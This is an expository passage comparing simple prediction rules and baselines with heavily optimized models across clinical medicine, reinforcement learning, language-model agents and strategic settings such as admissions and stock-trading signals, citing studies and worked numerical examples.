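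ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price, so they could copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received. After a correction for the number of tests, none of them, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, scored significantly better than the price.

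## Do simple rules still match complex models in medicine?

Doctors often have to combine several pieces of evidence into one prediction, such as whether a patient is about to become dangerously ill. They can use their own judgment, a short formula or a complex model fitted to thousands of patient records. Since the 1950s, researchers have found that simple formulas usually match or beat experts' judgment. This finding isn't evidence that optimization does harm, because an expert's judgment isn't an optimizer, though people sometimes cite it against complex models. Testing for harm requires comparing a simple formula with a more heavily fitted model, and in much of the evidence from such tests, the two perform about equally well.

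### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that formulas generally predicted better than trained experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later meta-analysis, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of studies and clinicians in 6–16%, with the rest close to ties. Clinicians did relatively worse when they also had information from an interview with the patient.

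*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argued that experts are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study it describes, doctors recorded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated how severe each patient's disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did predict survival.

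### Why equal weights lose so little

A *clinical prediction rule* turns a few facts about a patient into a score. For example, qSOFA helps doctors spot which patients with an infection are at high risk. It gives one point each for at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Two points signal high risk. A fully alert patient who takes 24 breaths a minute and has a systolic blood pressure of 95 scores 2.

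Every item in qSOFA has the same weight. Dawes studied equal weights for measurements on different scales, which have to be standardized first. He gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Suppose that test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 75, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The equal-weight scores are then

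first applicant: (750 − 650)/75 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.25 = 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53
second applicant: (680 − 650)/75 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.25 = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20

The second applicant ranks higher. If the test should count twice as much as the grades, the first would rank higher instead, by 1.87 to 1.60. But such reversals mostly affect applicants who are close. When the two measures are uncorrelated, the equal-weight score and the 2-to-1 score have a correlation of 0.95 across all applicants. When the measures have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two scores rises to 0.98.

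Suppose the 2-to-1 weights are the best possible and give a correlation of 0.50 with later success. Equal weights give 0.47 (0.95 × 0.50) in the uncorrelated case and 0.49 in the correlated one. Decision researchers call this a *flat maximum* because any weights near the best ones do almost as well. The same is true of weights on forecasts.

Fitted weights, however, contain estimation error. If the outcome has a variance of 1, estimating one extra weight from n cases adds roughly (1 − R²)/n to the squared error, where R is the best score's correlation with the outcome. In this example that is 0.75/n. Equal weights add 0.025 if the measures are uncorrelated, so fitted weights do better once there are about 30 cases, or 15 per predictor. If the measures have a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 84 cases, or 42 per predictor. Dawes cites simulations in which regression needed 15 to 20 cases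 per predictor to overtake equal weights.

Dawes also compared the methods on four data sets. Three of them, shown here, include a test of regression on new cases. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

| Prediction | Cases and predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
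| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Regression predicted clearly better than equal weights for the psychiatric patients, where it had 78 cases per predictor. Equal weights predicted better for both groups of students. At Oregon, the regression weights were estimated from half the sample, about 18 students per predictor, and tested on new cases. Three data sets can't show which method is better in general, but they fit the rule about sample size.

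Equal weights also depend on someone choosing relevant predictors and knowing whether each one rises or falls with the outcome. Adding three useless measures to two good ones, with all five uncorrelated with each other, lowers the score's correlation with the outcome from 0.50 to 0.32. Regression with enough data would give the useless measures weights near zero.

### Machine learning against logistic regression

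The usual simple method in medical research today is *logistic regression*. It estimates the probability p of an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Logistic regression fits its weights to data, so comparing it with machine learning is a comparison of light and heavy optimization. Methods like random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can also find curved relationships and *interactions* that analysts haven't specified in advance. In an interaction, the effect of one predictor depends on another, as when a drug is dangerous only for people with kidney disease.

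Researchers usually compare these models by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that tried both approaches on the same clinical problem, yielding 282 usable comparisons. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and 8 events per predictor. An event is a patient in the rarer outcome group.

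They checked each comparison for five problems. The most common was a biased or unclear test on new data. For example, some researchers had chosen the predictors or tuned the model using all the data, including the test cases. The other four were differences in how the two methods selected variables, handled continuous measurements, and corrected for rare outcomes, and in which predictors they could use.

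In the 145 comparisons with none of these problems, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the log-odds scale, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Leaked test data is a plausible reason, since a flexible model can exploit it more than a simple one, but the two groups of comparisons may also have differed in other ways. The 95% confidence interval around the average of zero is wide enough to include an advantage of about 0.03 for either side at an AUC of 0.75.

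The review provides only limited evidence about current methods. It left out studies that made predictions from images or other high-dimensional data, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer. It also counted penalized regression, which shrinks the weights, as logistic regression. In the seven studies with more than 100 predictors, where machine learning might be expected to do best, the median difference in AUC was close to zero, but all of the comparisons had a high risk of bias.

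*Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025), a newer meta-analysis on a single condition, found much the same. It pooled 14 studies and reports an AUC of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The machine-learning figure uses the best model from each study, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates it too. Three-quarters of the 28 studies in the review had a high risk of bias.

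AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model that gives every patient twice the correct risk could have a perfect AUC and still lead to far too much treatment. *Calibration* is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. None of the obesity studies checked it, and 79% of the studies in the 2019 review didn't address it.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, add that two samples of the same size from the same population can produce models that give the same patient very different risks. They argue that hospitals and funders would gain more from improving their data, for example by defining variables consistently and filling in missing records, than from using more complex models. They base this argument on earlier studies and didn't run an experiment to compare the gains from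 better data with those from a better model.

### Why patient records often favour simple models

Patient records often contain too few events for a flexible model to learn from. A study with 19 predictors and 8 events per predictor has 152 events. But 19 predictors form 171 pairs, so there is less than one event per possible two-way interaction. A model that searches among these interactions is likely to overfit. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression.

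There may also be few strong interactions to find. Many risk factors raise the risk whatever the patient's other characteristics, and logistic regression handles this well. For example, a factor that doubles the odds raises a 2% risk to 3.9% and a 20% risk to 33%. The absolute increase is much larger for the higher-risk patient, even though the model has no interaction term.

Errors, missing values and chance events obscure the remaining patterns. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that machine learning tends to do well when the signal is strong, as in handwriting recognition, but that the signal in clinical prediction is often weak.

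Hospitals differ too, so a pattern from one may not hold in another. For example, if doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried about a patient, a model might learn that patients who get the test are at high risk. At a hospital that tests everyone, that pattern disappears. The more patterns a model uses, the more of them can fail in this way.

Simple rules can also fail when the setting changes. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services within one hospital, including the emergency department and intensive care. In some services, several measurements that doctors routinely use to identify sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, didn't distinguish patients who had it from those who didn't. Scores with fixed rules became less accurate there, while machine-learning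 models were more stable. The developers had built the underlying system on data from the whole hospital, so it had already learned from a range of settings.

### The Epic sepsis model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognize as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals used it.

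Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

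Complexity didn't cause this failure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a penalized logistic regression. Singh mainly blamed the data that Epic used to define sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

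The proxy was therefore sepsis that doctors had recognized, dated to when they recognized it, while the true objective was to warn them about cases they hadn't noticed yet. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could appear accurate by detecting that treatment had begun. When Singh's team excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened, and used a stricter definition of sepsis, much of its apparent accuracy disappeared. Training on more records with the same labels wouldn't have solved this problem.

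The results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version whose AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, cancer patients and patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

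Epic's sepsis model didn't clearly do worse than simple rules. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared it with those three standard scores on 60,507 hospital admissions. At the alert threshold tested, Epic's model balanced catching sepsis and avoiding false alarms better than all three, but it gave warnings later than SIRS and SOFA.

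Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site.

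The newer model clearly performed better, but the trees may not explain all of the improvement. Epic also addressed earlier problems with its method, and all four health systems had retrained the model locally. Wong and colleagues couldn't test the model without that retraining, so they couldn't separate these effects.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis. Staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four systems, so one that works in one system may work badly in another.

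The second version's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group without showing its scores to clinicians. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions. Under the definition used to train it, the AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

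In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 still used the first. Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to test whether the second version reduces deaths.

### Where complex models win

Hospitals also use early warning scores to find patients who are getting worse for any reason. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and a nurse can add them up by hand. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared how well NEWS and several other scores predicted death on a ward or a move to intensive care within 24 hours, using data from 362,926 stays at seven hospitals.

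NEWS, a simple rule, beat the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial AI score, with an AUC of 0.829 to 0.808. But eCART, a boosted-tree model, beat both with 0.895. At thresholds where each score detected about half of the cases, 17.3% of eCART's alerts were correct, compared with 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for the Epic index. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with AgileMD, which sells eCART.

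*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* found a similar gap in a much larger set of about 133 million scores, with an AUC of 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS. In every hospital, eCART was the most accurate of the four scores tested. With this many records, a flexible model can learn interactions that would be mostly noise in a study of 1,250 patients.

Complex models have a larger advantage on medical images and free text, as Hu and colleagues note. A short formula can't use the millions of pixels in a scan unless a person first turns them into a few measurements, so the practical alternative to a complex model is usually a human reader. In results published in 2025 from the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

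A newer approach aims to help with small tables of data, where logistic regression has been hard to beat. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. It learned what relationships between columns tend to look like, and this knowledge makes it less likely to overfit a small sample, as the prior does in shrinkage.

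On standard tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took less than three seconds to beat a combination of strong methods that had been tuned for four hours. This shows that pretraining can reduce the need for data. But the tests covered many subjects besides medicine and split each table at random into training and test rows, so they don't show how well the model would do at a hospital whose patients or record-keeping differ from those in its examples.

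## When do reinforcement-learning policies lose to simple ones?

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation, such as how hard a robot should push with each joint. The program tries actions and receives a *reward*, which is a number such as a game score or, for a language model, a prediction of how much people would like its response. It then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

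Most policies today are neural networks. Simpler alternatives include acting at random, using a weighted sum of sensor readings, following a fixed script, and copying what a person or an earlier policy did.

### Memorizing the training levels

A policy overfits when it learns details of its training environment that don't carry over to others. In a video game with fixed levels, it might learn to jump whenever a certain cloud appears, without learning to recognize the pit that follows. Researchers often missed this because they tested policies in the same environments they trained them in.

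Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem with a game called CoinRun, in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so there is no shortage of new ones. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They ran the whole experiment five times. The table shows the average percentage of levels that the agents completed:

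| Training levels | Small network, seen levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, seen levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With both networks, agents trained on only 100 levels scored highest on those levels and lowest on new ones. All the agents practiced the same amount, so the extra levels helped by making practice more varied. The larger network did at least as well as the smaller one on new levels in nearly every row, so using a smaller network wasn't a remedy. Cobbe and colleagues found that replacing some of an agent's moves with random ones during training improved its results on new levels more than standard remedies did, such as penalizing large weights.

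An overfitted policy may still be much better than a simple one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested this by comparing trained agents with random play in eight games, including a version of CoinRun. The agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. On new levels, they clearly beat random play in five of the games. In CoinRun they scored 5.7, against 3.3 for random play. In Heist they scored 2.9, no better than random play at 3.2. Training for 25 million steps raised their score on seen Heist levels to 6.9, well above random play, but didn't improve their score on new ones.

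Some trained policies did worse than random play. A policy gives each action a probability, and Keshari tested both drawing actions from these probabilities and always taking the most probable one. In the game Miner, the same policies scored 5.9 on new levels when drawing actions and 0.6 when always taking the most probable one, while random play scored 1.2. One possible reason is that a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation can repeat a failing sequence forever, while random play eventually escapes. Training was only about 3% as long as in the original CoinRun experiments, so longer training might remove these losses.

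### Linear policies and random search

In the 2010s, researchers often tested reinforcement learning on simulated robots that run, hop or swim, usually with neural networks as policies. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) instead trained a *linear policy*, which sets the force at each joint to a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings plus a constant. They trained it three times on each of six robots, using different random seeds, and compared its scores with published scores for neural networks.

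The linear policy scored 366 on the swimmer, compared with 131 for the neural network. On the other five robots, it scored lower than the network, by margins ranging from under 1% to 14%. A slightly richer policy, which first passed the readings through fixed random sine waves, beat the neural network on five of the six robots.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training as well. Their method starts with all the weights of a linear policy at zero and repeats these steps:

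1. Make a small random change to the weights, and separately make the opposite change.
2. Run the robot with each version and compare the total rewards.
3. After doing this for many random changes, move the weights towards the versions that earned more.

They took the scores of rival methods from earlier papers. The table shows the best average reward within a given number of simulated steps:

| Robot | Steps | Random search | Best deep method in the comparison |
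|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | about 120 |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Walker | 1 million | 894 | about 3,500 |
| Walker | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
| Half-cheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 |

Random search also needed little computation. It typically reached a reward of 6,000 on the humanoid robot in 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 17 processor-hours. A similar search over neural-network policies had taken 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 processor-hours.

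The random-search figures in the table are averages over three seeds, and the settings were tuned on those same seeds. When Mania and colleagues ran 100 new seeds, random search succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on the walker. They also warn that researchers rarely count the runs used for tuning. Adding one more adjustable setting to their own method reduced the training needed on the walker from 89,600 attempts to 24,000.

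The results show that a neural network added little on these particular tests, some of which were easy to score well on. The humanoid robot, for instance, earns almost 5,000 points just by standing still for a full run, and the best policies in the 2017 study scored less than 7,000. The results don't show that optimization itself did harm, because random search is also an optimizer.

The tests were also narrow. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a robot given standard training walked well but fell over when pushed and couldn't get up. When they trained it from varied starting positions, including lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up but walked less well than the neural network. The policy with random sine waves was again the best. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objected that linear policies are unrealistic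 for tasks with very complex dynamics.

Robotics has since moved in that direction. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) reports that policies often need much larger networks to learn from human demonstrations than from computer-generated ones. Some networks in the paper's own simulated tests had 540 million parameters.

### Random search on language models

Random search has done better at training large networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied a close relative of Mania's method to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the method tested 30 randomly altered copies of the model and moved the model's weights towards the better ones. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

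Their method beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 60.5% accuracy, while the better of the two reinforcement-learning methods reached 32.5%. They tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for their own method throughout.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), a later comparison, didn't reproduce this lead. GRPO came out slightly ahead, with random search within 3–4 percentage points of it. The paper suggests that differences in how the two teams implemented GRPO, chose settings or measured results could explain the disagreement. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that random search also made small models forget more of their earlier abilities.

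An even simpler method, RandOpt, has no repeated steps. It makes many random changes to a trained model, keeps the versions that score best on a set of examples, and combines their answers by majority vote (*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, 2026). In *Neural Thickets* (2026), RandOpt beat PPO on four of seven tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. Voting probably accounts for part of this advantage. Evolution strategies, the step-by-step form of random search, beat RandOpt on five of the seven tests when it also used a majority vote.

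### Why untried actions look good

Trial and error is sometimes too slow or dangerous, so researchers also train policies on fixed recordings of what people or earlier policies did, which is called *offline* reinforcement learning. The default is to imitate the recorded behaviour, and a policy trained to get more reward can do much worse.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a junction. Taking the lift earns 2 points. Taking the corridor earns nothing at first, but turning left at the end earns 1 point. Turning right leads to a staircase, where the robot falls and loses 10 points. The recordings contain every action except the right turn. Rewards one step later count for 90% of their value.

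A standard method called Q-learning estimates the value Q of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow:

Q(action) = reward + 0.9 × highest Q among the next actions

If every estimate starts at 5, learning from the recordings changes them as follows:

1. The lift's estimate falls to 2 and the left turn's to 1, because the recordings contain their rewards.
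2. The right turn's estimate stays at 5, because nothing in the recordings corrects it.
3. The corridor's estimate becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because the right turn looks like the best action at its end.

The robot therefore takes the corridor, turns right and falls. It estimated this route's value at 4.5, but the true value is 0.9 × (−10) = −9. If the recordings contain the lift and the corridor equally often, a robot that imitates them earns 1.45 on average. A robot that maximizes reward using only recorded actions values the corridor at 0.9, takes the lift and earns 2.

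*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proved that an unseen action keeps its starting value when the method stores a separate estimate for every action. A neural network instead estimates the value from similar actions, and some of its estimates are too high. Choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select one of these, as in the optimizer's curse. A robot that could still practise would try the overvalued action once, fall and correct its estimate.

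Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on three sets of recordings of a simulated hopping robot. Each time, the agent did much worse than the policy that had made the recordings. In one test, two agents learned from the same data at the same time, but only one chose the actions, and the other did worse in every trial. When the recordings came from an expert, the agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for untried ones and failed. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found similar results on Atari games.

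One remedy is to choose the highest-valued action among those similar to the recorded ones. A simple version provably does at least as well as the recorded policy if actions have predictable results and the robot starts in a situation the data cover.

### When imitation is the better choice

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared imitation with a cautious form of reward maximization that lowers the estimates of rarely seen actions. Suppose a task's total reward is at most 1. Let N be the number of recorded steps, S the number of possible situations and H roughly the number of steps that matter in a task. C measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour, and it equals 1 if the data come from that policy. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the expected loss compared with the best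 policy is at most

imitation: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N
cautious reward maximization: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

For example, with 50 situations, a 100-step task and a million recorded steps, if C is 1.01, the limit is about 0.51 for imitation and 0.08 for reward maximization. Even slightly imperfect data can hurt imitation because small mistakes add up over a long task, and more data of the same quality doesn't help. If C is exactly 1, the limit for imitation falls to 0.005, and no method can guarantee much better in every environment. These are worst-case limits, so actual losses may be much smaller.

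Kumar and colleagues also found in experiments that reward maximization could clearly beat imitation when the data were noisy or rewards were rare. Reward maximization can combine the good parts of several mediocre recordings, while plain imitation copies the mistakes too. Even with expert data, it can do better than imitation if only a few moments in a task require exactly the right action.

Many methods combine the two. One that *Expert or not?* (2025) describes chooses the policy's action π to maximize

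λQ(π) − (π − a)²

where a is the recorded action and λ sets how much the estimated reward counts. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the default, and it has a cost when the default is poor. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a test in which the best action is the point (0, 0) but the recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). The policy settled somewhere in between. With the formula above, a Q that falls with the squared distance from the best action, and λ = 1, it would settle at (1, 1).

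*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still recommends imitation as the first baseline for any study of offline reinforcement learning. Park and Levine write that large-scale robot control today relies mainly on imitation, but they didn't compare it with reward maximization. Imitation's popularity may also reflect how hard it is to define rewards and practise safely with real robots.

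Park and Levine's experiments complicate the usual view of overfitting. In two simulated tasks, robots that imitated demonstrations generally kept their performance or improved as training continued, even though their prediction error on new demonstrations was rising. In two comparisons, a larger set of demonstrations from the same source gave slightly worse results. An overfitted policy may stay close to a particular recorded motion and so avoid drifting into unfamiliar situations, but Park and Levine haven't yet tested this explanation directly.

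### Language-model agents against simple scripts

Language models can also act as agents that call software tools, and a natural default is then a fixed script. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tested models as assistants at public-transport kiosks. A script that always called the route planner and then the fare calculator scored 77.1 overall. Most models beat it, including Ministral 8B (85.7), but Mistral Nemo 12B scored 56.7. The script scored 93.5 on routes but only 52.1 on questions that depended on time, which required more than passing on a tool's answer.

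The script's advantage was larger in an earlier test with small open models. In *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025), a fixed rule saved 34 victims in simulated rescues, compared with 28.5 for the best model tested, although the best models were better at putting urgent cases first. The tested models are now well behind the best available, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

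Simple methods also do well against elaborate systems built from the same language model. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that repeatedly selects and rewrites programs, with asking a model for many programs and keeping the best. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, the simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A version that showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs matched or beat it on six.

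Gideoni and colleagues also used automated search to design agents that solve competition mathematics problems by calling a language model several times. Every search method chose a design that did worse on new problems than a majority vote among the model's answers. The searches had scored each design on only three noisy runs, and the chosen designs' scores fell when the researchers tested them ten times on the original problems. The searches had partly selected for luck, as in the optimizer's curse.

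## What happens when others adapt to the optimizer?

A rule can work when it is chosen and then fail because people adapt to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit promising students. Studies have found that students whose parents own many books do better, so the number of books at home looks like a useful predictor. But once parents know that the school counts books, they can fill an attic with cheap ones that nobody reads, and the number becomes a poor predictor of how well the child will do.

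More data from before the school used the rule would help with noise or overfitting, but not with this problem. It would only make the school more confident in a rule that is about to fail. Testing the rule on held-out records from the same years would also miss the problem, because parents then had no reason to buy books for show.

### Published trading signals

Stock-market research offers a way to separate adaptation from the other causes, because the data behind each finding ends before the finding is published. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 variables that earlier research had found to predict which shares would do better. Compared with their returns in the original data, portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less between the end of that data and publication, and 58% less after publication.

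Few traders know about a finding before it is published, so the 26% fall should mostly reflect luck and overfitting in the original studies. It is an upper estimate of those effects because researchers often circulate drafts and present at conferences before publication, and some traders may already have used the signals. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the signals from the publications and whose trading reduced the gains.

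Some of their other results fit this explanation. Signals earned more among shares that are risky and hard to trade, where they are harder to exploit. Returns also fell more for signals that originally earned more, but that fits both explanations, since such signals attract more traders and probably owed more to luck.

The 32 points may overstate the effect of publication. Trading patterns that researchers found by brute-force computer search have lost about as much of their original return as published ones, so publication can't be the whole explanation. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how far published signals' risk-adjusted returns fell on later data. Returns fell more for newer signals, possibly because investors now put more money into each new finding or because researchers now try more ideas on the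 same data. The other important predictors relate directly to overfitting.

The average signal kept 42% of its original return after publication, so adaptation doesn't always make a strategy worse than the default. But trading costs can turn the remaining return into a loss. If using the signal in the example means trading the portfolio's full value every month at a cost of 0.5%, a profit of 0.5% a month after costs becomes a loss of 0.08% once the signal is published.

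*AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (Alsahli, 2026) argues that private investors who rely on similar AI models will crowd into the same trades and make the same mistakes. If so, fund managers who think independently could profit from the mispriced shares.

### Applicants who pay to raise their scores

Hardt and colleagues model the school's problem as a game with two moves. First, an institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Then each person can change their data, and does so if being accepted is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes. The institution wants to judge people correctly by their original data.

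For example, suppose that 100 people apply to a college, ten at each score from 0 to 9, and that those with an original score of at least 5 would do well. A place is worth $1,000 to each applicant. Each extra point costs $300 and doesn't improve the applicant's ability, so applicants will buy up to three points if that gets them in. Instead of the score, the college could use a cruder rule that nobody can buy their way past, such as a teacher's yes-or-no recommendation that is right for 80% of applicants.

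| Rule | Correct decisions before applicants react | Correct decisions after they react | Cost to qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit scores of 5 or more | 100% | 70% | $0 |
| Follow the teacher's recommendation | 80% | 80% | $0 |
| Admit scores of 8 or more | 70% | 100% | $18,000 |

A rule that admits applicants with scores of 5 or more makes no errors on past data. Once the college announces the rule, the 30 applicants with scores of 2, 3 and 4 buy enough points to get in, and the rule does worse than the teacher's recommendation.

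The college can do better still by anticipating the reaction. With a threshold of 8, qualified applicants who score 5, 6 or 7 will pay to reach it. Someone who scores 4 would have to spend $1,200 on a place worth $1,000, so unqualified applicants stay out. Hardt and colleagues developed an efficient way to learn such rules when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do here. On spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

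A badly wrong estimate of the costs can still do harm. If each point really cost $600, applicants could afford only one. The threshold of 8 would then shut out 20 qualified applicants and be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the original threshold of 5. If a point cost only $100, everyone could afford the top score, and no threshold would work.

The stricter rule also makes qualified applicants spend effort or money to get places they deserve. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this spending the *social burden* and proves that, for many cost functions, any gain in the institution's accuracy increases the burden.

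Some institutions, especially in credit scoring, keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues object that rules can leak, that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, and that regulations sometimes require disclosure. Gaming is less of a problem if the easiest way to raise a score is to study, because studying makes applicants better qualified.

### Predictions that change the outcome

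People can also change an outcome without trying to game anything. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to strong public health measures. The disease then spreads less than predicted, and the forecast looks wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on those data:

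performative risk of θ = average of loss(z, θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data wouldn't change it.

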